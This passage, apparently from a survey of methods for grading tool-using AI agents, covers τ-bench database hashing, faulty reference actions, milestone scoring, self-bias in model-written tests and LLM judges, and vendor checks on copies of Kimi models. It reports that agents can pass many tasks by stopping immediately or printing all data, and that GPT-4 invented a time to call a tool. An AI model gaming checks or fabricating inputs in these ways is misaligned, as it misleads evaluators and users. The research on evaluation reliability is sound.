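The best-known example is τ-bench, which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched in 2024. It has 165 tasks in retail and air travel, according to a comparison of benchmarks in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). A language model plays the customer, and the tested model talks to it and calls the company's tools. The grading has five steps:

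1. The software loads a fresh copy of the company's database into a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm.
2. The tested model's calls read and change that copy.
3. When the conversation ends, the software reduces the whole database to a hash, a short code that changes if any entry changes.
4. The software loads another fresh copy, runs the stored reference actions on it and calculates the hash of the result.
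5. The run passes if the two hashes are equal. On some tasks, the model's replies must also contain a required piece of text, such as a price.

This removes most of the penalty for tool-use style, because a lookup doesn't change the database. In the retail exchange that Claude, Kimi-K2 and GPT-5 all completed, GPT-5 would lose nothing for skipping the email lookup.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much different kinds of calls matter under this scoring. It compared τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Thinking with successful reference runs, counting calls that change data separately from read-only calls. Each additional difference in the number of data-changing calls cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and domain, compared with only 1% to 19% for read-only calls. The contrast is partly built into the scoring, because an extra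 lookup, unlike an extra refund, cannot change the database. Read-only calls may show a small effect because models look up more when they are struggling.

### Mistakes that the target inherits

The target comes from replaying the reference actions, so an error in those actions can make the target wrong. People annotated and checked the actions in τ-bench, but Cuadron and colleagues still found mistakes. In one retail task, the stored action exchanges an item for the identical item, although the shop's policy requires a different option. In an airline task, the stored actions include sending a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wants to do neither. A model that follows the policy ends with a database that differs from the target, so it fails.

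Such mistakes are common in the airline tasks. The airline *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for AI agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answers, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. The highest reported success rate is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 without known faults. If both sets of results cover the same 13 agents, those agents average 62% on the 26 tasks and about 25% on the other 24. Excluding the faulty tasks also widens the gap between the best and worst agents from 38 to 51 percentage points.

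In the agreement formula, replaying a reference brings *s*, the chance that two correct runs match, close to 1, but it doesn't correct wrong references. With *s* = 1 and the other original values, Model X would score 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865 and Model Y would score 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.76, so the better model would rank first. *s* can still fall below 1 if a task has several correct end states, such as when a customer would accept either of two flights.

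Sierra reports in its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement that it has since corrected many of the stored actions, using an audit by Amazon and suggestions from outside contributors, including Anthropic. A developer has more reason to report mistakes that lower its own models' scores, so developers' corrections could introduce some bias. Sierra does not report in the announcement which models gained from the changes.

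### Checking conditions instead of the whole database

A benchmark can also check only the conditions that matter to the user. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the database comparison for retail and airlines but used this kind of check for a new telecoms domain. The simulated customer in that domain has tools too, because some repairs have to be made on the customer's phone.

The telecoms tasks are built from small faults. Each fault has a function that creates it (such as turning on airplane mode), the calls that repair it, and an assertion, a condition that must hold at the end (such as the phone having service). Software combined these into 2,285 tasks and confirmed that the assertions held only after all the repair calls had been made. The main benchmark uses 114 of them.

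Only the assertions count towards the telecoms score. The repair calls prove that a solution exists, but the tested model can take any other route that restores the service. On these tasks, o4-mini succeeded 42% of the time and GPT-4.1 34%. Luo and colleagues found the same order in MCP-Universe. o4-mini therefore beats GPT-4.1, the model that supplied MCPEval's references, on two benchmarks that check outcomes.

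An assertion can miss side effects. A model that restores the customer's service but also moves them to a more expensive plan still passes a check on the service. Comparing the whole database catches the change of plan, but it also rejects harmless differences, such as the wording of a note. AppWorld, a benchmark with 750 tasks across nine apps, has separate tests for task completion and unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak*.

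τ²-bench's software also offers action matching, which requires every stored repair call to appear in the run. The telecoms domain doesn't use it. A builder who turned it on would bring the reference trajectory back into the score.

### Milestones and facts found by any tool

Some benchmarks also grade what happens during a run. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, describe an Apple benchmark based on milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. In one task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

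- The cellular setting changes to on.
- The model calls `search_contacts` with the right arguments, before or after the setting changes.
- The model then calls `send_message` with the right arguments.
- The message database then contains a message with the exact phone number and roughly the right text.

The software compares each turn of the conversation with each milestone and gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It then finds the assignment of turns to milestones that has the highest average similarity and respects the required order. The final score is

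score = milestone score × I(minefield score = 0)

where I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A single minefield therefore reduces the score to 0. In one impossible task, the model needed the current time but had no tool to get it. GPT-4 made up a time and used it to call `timestamp_diff`, which was a minefield.

The first and last milestones in the text message task check outcomes, but the middle two require particular tools. A model that found the phone number in an earlier message would miss the second milestone despite sending the right text. Two experts at Apple wrote and tested the 1,032 scenarios, so the milestones may reflect the experts' habits rather than a model's.

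In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu and colleagues (not the MCPEval team) give credit for facts instead of particular calls. Each of their 191 tasks has a program that checks the final result, and this check alone decides whether a model succeeds. To study the process as well, they had several people solve each task independently, then pooled the facts, intermediate results and states these solutions relied on. The resulting evidence graphs contain 11,846 items, about 62 per task, each with its own automatic check.

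In an expenses audit, for example, one item might be the total on a receipt. A model gets credit for finding it whether it inspects the image, runs text recognition or writes a script. A preparatory call also gets credit if a later call uses its result to obtain new evidence, but repeating a search for a known fact does not.

The share of calls that earn credit distinguishes models with the same success rate. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 tasks that required them to work out a strategy. Astra averaged 26 calls per task and Kimi 62. In successful runs, 52% of Astra's calls earned credit, compared with 34% of Kimi's. Double-checking lowers this secondary score but can't turn a success into a failure. Some uncredited calls may also have been useful, because a graph built from a few people's solutions can omit sensible exploration.

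A model can fail an outcome check or a milestone because the simulated user made a mistake. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for the simulated customers in τ-bench's retail domain, including 12% with critical errors. In telecoms, where the simulated customer's actions are restricted by its tools, the rates were 16% and 6%. In ToolSandbox, the simulated user's error rate was about 8% with each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its errors affected the three models about equally.

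### GISAgentBench: model-written solutions, graded by output

*GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a frontier model to write the reference solutions but graded other models mainly on the files they produced. The benchmark has 349 tasks in geographic information systems (GIS), software for maps and spatial data. One task is to draw a 400-metre zone around each census tract in New York and calculate how much of that zone is parkland.

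The tasks come from about 110,000 discussions on GIS Stack Exchange, a forum for users of geographic information software. Pothuri and colleagues selected problems that need several steps and adapted each one to new data, so that no published answer existed.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then wrote a solution to each task with the same 128 tools that the tested models would have. Running the solution produced the target file. Fable 5 could also read the data directly and write Python code to check the result. The reference solutions average 11.7 tool calls, and the longest has 43.

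An automatic check compared every step with the tool definitions. Three GIS experts from the research team then traced the solutions by hand and inspected intermediate files and maps. They found mistakes that the software had missed, such as a slope calculated from elevation data without a suitable map projection. The team removed ambiguous tasks.

Pothuri and colleagues kept Fable 5 out of the comparison but tested Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. Each task specifies in advance the file's columns, its coordinate system and how far its numbers may differ from the target. The table shows the share of tasks solved within those limits, a partial-credit score for similarity to the target file, and the average number of calls.

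| Model | Tasks solved | Output similarity | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7% | 66.3% | 25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.5% | 60.6% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5% | 59.5% | 28.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 53.8% | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8% | 43.6% | 22.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.3% | 38.0% | 22.1 |

Gemini made more than twice as many calls as the average reference, so strict matching would probably have marked many of its correct runs wrong. Its lead over Claude is only 11 tasks, and each model attempted each task once, so their ranking is uncertain.

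Grading the file does not remove all of Fable 5's influence, because some choices of method change the result. In terrain analysis, the models' success rate was the second lowest of the five types of task, but their output similarity was the highest. Many results fell just outside the permitted range, and some of these may have come from a different but reasonable method. Pothuri and colleagues analysed 1,381 failed runs, and 190 of them were on tasks where every model failed in the same way. They think this points to a problem with the task rather than the models.

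### Evidence that resemblance can track success

GISAgentBench also provides evidence against the claim that comparison with one model's calls distorts rankings. Pothuri and colleagues measured how closely the broad types of each model's key operations matched those in the reference. Across the six models, this measure had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of tasks solved.

If the comparison had favoured Claude Opus 4.6 for its resemblance to Fable 5, its closeness should have been unusually high for its success rate. We calculate that, with a correlation of 0.99, any one model can be only about two percentage points off the trend, so any family advantage at this coarse level must have been small.

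The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.91 to 0.999, so sampling error alone can't explain the result, even with only six models. The models' range of ability matters more than their number, because the best model solved almost three times as many tasks as the worst, and most measures related to competence will correlate strongly over such a range. The same happened in MCPEval's finance tasks, but not in its other four domains.

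Broad categories also hide most differences in style, because two tools that do the same kind of operation count as a match even if their names and arguments differ. The result therefore supports coarse matching as a way to rank models of very different ability. It provides little evidence about strict match, which Pothuri and colleagues did not report.

The two measures are not independent, because the target files and the reference operations come from the same solutions. A mistake in a solution could lower a good model's score on both measures.

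Even a correlation of 0.99 between averages doesn't make closeness a good test of a single run. The models performed 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks. In 195 failed runs, the model performed every required operation in a valid order and still produced a wrong file. Pothuri and colleagues use closeness only to diagnose failures, partly because a task can have many equally valid trajectories.

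### How often do experts disagree with official verdicts?

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (July 2026) tested whether benchmark verdicts agree with human judgement. Three experts read the complete records of 496 runs and decided whether each had done what the user asked. They disagreed with the benchmark verdict on 92 runs (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Main grading method | Model audited | Runs | Disagreements | Rate |
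|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Database and text checks | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Call and state checks | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Checking states with a program did not guarantee a low rate of grading errors. BFCL v4, a later version of the Berkeley leaderboard, combines accepted-value lists for calls with checks on a simulated system's state. In a closer review of 50 multi-turn tasks, 20 of the 25 official failures were state mismatches. Some were real failures, where the model had left out a required action, but others came from differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request.

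In τ²-bench Retail, eight of the 11 wrong verdicts were too strict and three were too lenient. In one of the strict cases, a user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. (The audit lists this case under retail despite the flights.) Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, so the model answered $708. It made all five expected calls, and the final database was correct. The run failed because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the flights the user was cancelling.

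In one case where the verdict was too lenient, a user asked to return two orders, and the model transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the database was supposed to remain unchanged. The experts counted this as a failure, but the benchmark's annotators may have considered the transfer correct, since their target contained no return either.

An agent can pass many tasks this way by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6.0% of its retail tasks. For example, if a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should check the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that gives up without checking gets the same credit. If the agent instead prints all the data, it also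 satisfies some text checks, and the pass rates rise to 40% and 9.6%.

The auditors also ran all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with the same setup. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The model's behaviour varied between runs, and the grading varied too because the software generated new criteria for each task every time. If each model is run only once, a lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

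The researchers audited each benchmark with only one model, so their error rates do not show which models the mistakes favour. The choice of model may also explain some of the differences between benchmarks, since they used Kimi-K2.6 only for τ²-bench Retail.

The same researchers built Tool-Veritas, a benchmark meant to avoid these problems. Programs check facts in the sandbox after each turn, such as whether the model created a file or updated a record. An LLM judge grades only qualities that a program can't easily check, such as the clarity of a confirmation, and can't overturn a failed check. On 70 tasks with six models, Tool-Veritas's grades matched experts' grades in 401 of 420 runs (95.5%) and were too strict in the other 19.

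Comparing that figure with the audit's results makes it look more impressive than it is. The experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a grader that passed every run would have agreed with them 87% of the time. The tasks and most of the models also differ from those in the audit.

Tool-Veritas covered several models, so its results give some indication of which models its mistakes affect. It marked none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct runs as failures, but six of GPT-4o-mini's. The experts passed GPT-4o-mini and GLM-5 on 64 tasks each, while Tool-Veritas passed GPT-4o-mini on 58 and GLM-5 on 62. With only 19 mistakes in total, this difference could be chance, but it illustrates how an outcome check could also favour some models.

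### Waste, risk and tasks without a final state

Grading only the final state can miss a bad process. A model that makes 50 unnecessary lookups leaves the same database as one that makes none, so ToolSandbox reports the number of turns separately from its milestone score. Grading the final state can also miss risky steps, such as opening other customers' records while looking for the right one, or canceling the wrong order and then restoring it. A benchmark needs rules about the calls themselves to catch these steps, such as a minefield that forbids opening an unrelated record.

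Read-only tasks need a different check because every run leaves the database unchanged. If a user asks for the cheapest flight, the software has to grade the answer, and a model could guess it correctly. *EnvFactory* argues that neither a reference trajectory nor the final state is always enough to judge a run. Its researchers trained models with a reward that combined both. On multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, a small Qwen model scored highest, at 41.4%, when the two had equal weight. It scored lower when the reward used only one. A reference may therefore be useful in training even when it would be unfair as the only test. The researchers did not examine whether read-only tasks caused the difference.

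Some tasks, such as advising a customer or designing an attractive map, have no final state that a program can check. Pothuri and colleagues left open-ended tasks and purely cartographic work out of GISAgentBench for this reason. People or an LLM judge must grade such tasks, and an LLM judge can have its own biases.

Even when a program could check the result, someone has to build the sandbox. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues note that fully deterministic systems like those behind τ-bench and AppWorld are expensive to build and revise. They propose having a language model simulate the system instead and grading the final state of the simulation. This could make outcome checks practical for more tools, but mistakes in the simulation could cause wrong verdicts.

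## Does the same bias appear when one model writes the tasks or judges the runs?

A language model can influence a benchmark without supplying reference trajectories, either by writing the tasks or by judging the runs when no program can check the result. Researchers have found that models can favour themselves and related models in both roles, although most of the evidence comes from text answers rather than tool calls.

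### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured how much better models do on tests that they wrote themselves. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of seven models on the same benchmark. The bias is then

self-bias = relative accuracy on the model's own benchmark − relative accuracy on a human-written benchmark

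A self-bias of 0.1 means that a model with average accuracy on the human benchmark would score 10% above average on its own benchmark. The seven models' self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average accuracy is 60%, these biases add about 6 percentage points in mathematics and 3.5 in language understanding.

To find the sources of the bias, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the benchmark at a time.

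| Source of bias | What the researchers tested | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions with the model's answers as the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | Human questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three effects add up to more than the total bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so they show only roughly how much each source contributes. Wrong answers clearly contribute the most, and they help the model in the same way that copied mistakes do in the agreement formula.

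Each of these mathematics and language questions has only one right answer, so the figures don't reflect the effect of valid alternatives. The measured sizes of the bias therefore can't be applied to tool use, where more than one call can be valid.

Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias to nearly zero by combining several models' tests. The models also reworded each other's questions and used each other's answers to correct the answer key. The correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. However, the method gives less weight to a test whose results differ from the combined results, so it could discount a good but unusual test.

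### Writing the test and grading it

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested models as both task writers and judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations. The table shows each translator's average rank, where lower is better.

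| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on the other two, so it looked like the best or the worst translator depending on the test.

To separate the effect of writing the test from that of grading it, Xu and colleagues graded translations of the model-written texts with MetricX-QE, an automatic measure of translation quality that is unrelated to the three models. They defined self-bias as the difference between a model's rank on its own test and its average rank on the other two. With MetricX-QE as the grader, self-bias was 0.12 ranks for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for Claude. When the models also did the grading, it rose to 0.26 for Gemini, 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and 0.55 for Claude.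 Writing the test accounts for about four-fifths of GPT-4.1's self-bias but only about a sixth of Claude's.

Part of the advantage comes from the models' poor writing in languages they know less well. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. Gemini had no advantage on its own test in Kurdish, the best-resourced of the four languages. Xu and colleagues chose less common languages because all three models translate the common ones almost perfectly, which makes any bias hard to measure. Requests for tool use are usually in English, so the bias from poor writing may be much weaker in tool-use tests.

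### A benchmark with little family advantage

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such advantage. In its problems, a model must find an anomaly in a text, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest of a passage. One model writes a problem, checks it and tries to solve it. If it succeeds, it writes a harder version and tries again.

The bias index is the average accuracy of models from the generator's family minus the average accuracy of all other models. It was −0.53 percentage points for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini, 2.00 for Claude and −0.57 for Llama.

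This index doesn't correct for how strong each family is. It also seems to cover only seven of the twelve models tested, because we can reproduce it from the published accuracies only by leaving out the other five, which are mostly older or smaller. With all twelve, GPT's index would be about +14 and Claude's about −9, largely because Claude 3.5 Haiku did very badly on every benchmark. A fairer test, which we calculated for the seven models, is whether a family does better on its own benchmark than on the other three.

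| Family | Lead on its own benchmark | Average lead on the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.5 | −3.2 | +2.7 |
| Gemini | −0.2 | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Claude | +2.0 | +3.2 | −1.2 |
| Llama | −0.6 | +1.0 | −1.6 |

The correction removes Claude's apparent advantage and gives GPT a small one, mainly because the GPT models did poorly on Llama's benchmark. With 700 problems per benchmark, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Yoa and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds up, although their index alone was weak evidence for it.

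Several differences from the other two studies could explain the result:

- **Selection.** The software keeps a problem once the generating model fails it, which should count against that model. MCPEval does the reverse and keeps a task once GPT-4.1 solves it. However, GPT-4o still solved 72% of its own final problems, so many of them were probably kept for another reason, such as failed attempts to write a harder version.
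- **Answer key.** The generating model plants the anomaly itself, so the key is probably more accurate than one that a model produces by solving the problems.
- **Grading.** Each problem has a fixed answer, so no LLM judge is needed.

No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

A small test with tool calls also found no advantage for the task writer. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Apple benchmark in which models use up to 511 tools to act on requests that involve images. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original tasks, and the researchers had GPT-5.4 write 100 more from the same outlines. GPT-5.4 solved 31% of its own tasks and 39% of 100 Gemini-written ones, a difference of 8 points. The three other models tested also did worse on the GPT-5.4 tasks, by 6 points on average. With only 100 tasks in each set, the test could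 have missed an advantage of several points.

Ma and colleagues also point out a possible bias in their task selection. They gave Claude 4.5 Opus the expected results and used its runs to check that each task could be solved. People reviewed the tasks and corrected or removed faulty ones. Opus then ranked first among the tested models, with 48.8% against 48.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This lead is two tasks out of 258, so even a slight selection effect could have produced it.

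### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge that gives its own answers the highest scores may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two with human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models and three people rated each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The researchers then fitted the equation

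judge's score = *a* + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family

where *a* allows for how generous the judge is and which quality it is rating. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if another model from its family did. Otherwise they are 0. γ and λ therefore measure the extra points that a judge gives itself and its relatives for answers that people rated equally.

The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so the bias could change the order of closely matched models.

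The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this link effectively disappeared once the researchers accounted for the human ratings. This makes it slightly less likely that length explains o3's high completion score in the MCPEval study.

The method depends on the human ratings being a good measure of quality. If a judge's answers have a real strength that people overlook, the equation counts the extra points the judge gives them as bias. As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with ratings from judges in other model families and got similar results.

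In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked objectively without human ratings. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The researchers looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. In those pairs, a judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful if it is wrong.

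Most self-preference in strong models was legitimate. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 pairs and wrong in 4. If it prefers all 96 correct answers and 86% of the wrong ones, then 96 / (96 + 3.4) = 97% of its self-preferences are legitimate.

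The 86% may not show favouritism, because a model that makes a mistake in a calculation may accept the same wrong answer whichever model wrote it. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. The distinction matters little for a benchmark, since the judge rewards models that share its mistakes in either case. Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict reduced the problem, especially with models trained to reason at length.

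The two studies are compatible because Chen and colleagues found that much of a strong model's preference for its own answers reflects their real quality, while Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured the preference that remained after accounting for quality. Neither study tested tool use. A trajectory contains habits that a judge from the same model family might favour, such as repeated checks, but it also contains tool results that no model wrote. The size of the bias, and even which model families show it, may therefore differ for tool calls.

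### Grading a trajectory without a reference

Judges of tool use can work without a reference trajectory. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, developed a method called TRACE for this purpose. (This is not the team behind *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.) After each call, the software adds the tool's name, the input and the output to an "evidence bank". An LLM judge then uses the bank to measure three things:

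- **Efficiency.** If the final answer is correct, the judge picks out the smallest set of evidence needed to reach it. The score is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole bank. If 3 of 4 calls were needed, efficiency is 0.75.
- **Hallucination.** The judge checks whether the model's reasoning at each step follows from the evidence collected so far.
- **Adaptivity.** If a tool fails, the judge checks whether the model notices and tries a sensible alternative.

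TRACE measures efficiency relative to the route the model took. A model that finds a customer by name gets the same score as one that finds the customer by email, if each uses everything it looks up. This removes one of the main causes of ground-truth bias.

To test TRACE, the researchers started with correct trajectories from GTA, a benchmark for tool use with images. GPT-4o reordered the calls where order didn't matter, then inserted labelled flaws such as unnecessary calls and unsupported claims. Three models checked the results, and a person reviewed a sample. This produced 761 trajectories.

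With GPT-4.1 as the judge, TRACE correctly classified 94% of steps as efficient or inefficient, compared with 81% without the evidence bank. For hallucination, accuracy rose only from 94% to 95%. On a second set of trajectories, built from the m&m's benchmark, the evidence bank made little difference to the larger judges but helped Llama 3.1 8B considerably.

The test is easier than real grading in two ways. A model was instructed to insert the flaws, which may be more obvious than the mistakes agents make on their own. The correct alternatives also differed only in the order of the same calls, so the test doesn't show how well TRACE handles alternatives that use a different lookup tool or fewer calls.

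TRACE also applies its own standard of good style. Its instructions for inserting inefficiency include repeating a call to double-check information, so a careful model loses points for a habit that some users would want. In the earlier flight cancellation example, reading the reservation first would probably lower the efficiency score. The score therefore helps describe how a model works, but it isn't enough to determine which model is better.

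### How closely do judges agree with experts?

Ma and colleagues compared LLM judges with human experts on complete tool-use runs. Three experts independently graded 100 runs from five agents, and their majority verdict served as the standard. Pairs of experts agreed on 89% of the runs on average. The majority passed 44 runs and failed 56.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Successful runs wrongly failed | Failed runs wrongly passed |
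|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 6.8% | 17.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 27.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 40.9% | 3.6% |

The best judges agreed with the experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. Their agreement was well above the 56% that a judge would get by marking every run as failed. But they made very different kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.4 marked two in five of the successful runs as failed, so its pass rates would be far too low.

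Unlike many judges, these were given the conditions for completing each task and a list of differences between the expected and actual database, as were the experts. The 86% therefore measures how well Claude applies a detailed marking scheme, and a judge that sees only the user's request and the run could do much worse. Claude's verdicts were fairly stable. When it graded the same runs three times, the pass rate's standard deviation was less than one point, far less than the variation in LiveMCPBench's scores between complete reruns.

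The researchers also had three of the judges grade ten agents on all the tasks. The judges ranked the agents nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, but the Qwen judge seemed to favour Qwen agents. It gave them pass rates averaging 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, compared with 1.3 points higher for other agents. General leniency towards weak agents doesn't explain this well, because GLM 4.6V, one of the weakest, gained nothing. GPT-5.4 led the mid-sized Qwen 3.5-27B by 7 points when Gemini was the judge, but the two were level when Qwen was.

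The Claude judge showed no such preference, although an earlier Claude Sonnet model did when judging text in *Play Favorites*. Evaluators therefore can't infer from results on one kind of task whether a model family's judges are biased on another.

### Using a judge to check agreement scores

A judge can make many mistakes and still rank models correctly if it makes them equally often for every model. Take Models X and Y from the earlier example, which solve 95% and 80% of tasks but score 52% and 65% on agreement. With the Qwen judge's error rates from the table, their pass rates would be

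X: 0.95 × 0.932 + 0.05 × 0.179 = 0.89

Y: 0.80 × 0.932 + 0.20 × 0.179 = 0.78

The judge scores X 11 points higher than Y, which reveals the reversal. X would still lead if Y also belonged to the judge's model family and gained 5.5 points (6.8 minus 1.3) from it. But the same advantage could reverse the order if the models' true success rates were less than about 7 points apart.

*MM-ToolSandBox* reports what share of the tools on a stored solution path each agent called. Claude 4.5 Sonnet called 81% and Kimi-K2.6 called 73%, so a score based on those tools would favour Claude. But all three judges passed Kimi more often, by 8 to 14 points, and the gap was smallest when Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged its own runs and Kimi's. A program that compared the final database with the expected one gave both agents the same partial-credit score, 0.817. The evidence for Kimi's lead is therefore mixed, but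 Claude's closer match to the stored path did not come with better results on either measure.

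## When is a single reference acceptable, and how should its scores be reported?

A single reference is acceptable when the evaluator is measuring how closely one system resembles another. This applies to companies that run copies of an open model, since every copy should behave like the original. An evaluator who uses one model's calls to rank different models needs further checks, including a human audit.

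### Checking copies of the same model

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many vendors run them on their own servers and sell access. Every vendor starts from the same weights, but errors in its software can change how the model behaves. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* looks for such errors by sending a vendor 4,000 requests and comparing the responses with those of Moonshot's official service. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduced a successor to the tool, Moonshot explained that users need to distinguish a model's own weaknesses from faults in a vendor's software.

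The main measure considers only whether the model responds to each request by calling a tool. It ignores which tool the model calls. There are four possible results:

- **True positive (TP):** both the vendor's copy and the official service call a tool.
- **False positive (FP):** only the vendor's copy calls a tool.
- **False negative (FN):** only the official service calls a tool.
- **True negative (TN):** neither calls a tool.

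The score is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

which is the same combination of precision and recall as in the earlier flight example, written as counts of requests. It equals 1 if the two services always make the same decision.

Moonshot also reran the official service and compared the results with the service's own earlier record. The rerun scored well below 1 because the model's output is partly random.

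| Model | Official service, average | Official service, lowest run | Accepted from vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | 76% | 75.81% | 73% |
| K2-0905 | 84% | 82.71% | 80% |

The 73% threshold therefore applies only to K2 Thinking. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which adapts the test for another evaluation toolkit, also pairs that threshold with the K2 Thinking requests.

In the record for K2 Thinking, the official service called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests. If a rerun calls tools equally often, an F1 of 76% means it makes a different decision on about 940 requests, almost a quarter of the total. The overall score still hardly changes from run to run, because these differences average out over so many requests. A vendor's score of 68% is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

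F1 can make a poor copy look better than it is. In Moonshot's results from November 2025, the vendor Chutes scored 68.1% for K2 Thinking, although its copy called a tool on 3,657 requests, nearly twice as many as the official service. By our calculation, a copy that called a tool on every request would score 66%. For K2 Thinking, then, a score of 66% is very bad and 76% is as good as the original.

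The test has helped to find real faults. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running K2-0905 on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. The first attempt produced only 248 tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service, so its F1 can't have been above about 32%. The engineer traced the problem to three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply.
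- It converted empty messages into a form that put stray text into the prompt.
- It discarded valid calls whose identifiers had a slightly unusual format.

After changes to the model's prompt template, F1 rose to 83.57%, about the same as the official service's agreement with itself, but only 76% of the calls were valid, compared with 100% on the official service. The vLLM copy sometimes called tools that the request did not offer, which Moonshot's own software prevents. The model's training was not at fault and the copy called tools at the right times, so F1 alone would have missed the problem. Moonshot's test therefore reports the share of valid calls separately.

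The right threshold also depends on the model and the requests. MiniMax, which develops the open M2 models, adopted the same F1 measure but asks vendors for at least 98%, because stable vendors never scored below 98.2% in ten repeated tests. Since April 2026, its published results have instead used labels that mark whether each request should lead to a tool call, and the score is the share of requests on which the model's behavior matches the label. EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* lists 102 requests in the default set. The official service can also be marked wrong under this measure, and MiniMax reports 98.8% for its own M3 model. This is closer to a test of correctness, provided the labels are right.

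### Using the same test on a different model

FLock-io's *Vendor Verifier* extends Moonshot's test to any model. Its instructions show how to compare GPT-4o with K2-0905 on 2,000 requests and give this sample output:

| | Kimi called a tool | Kimi did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o called a tool | 510 | 475 |
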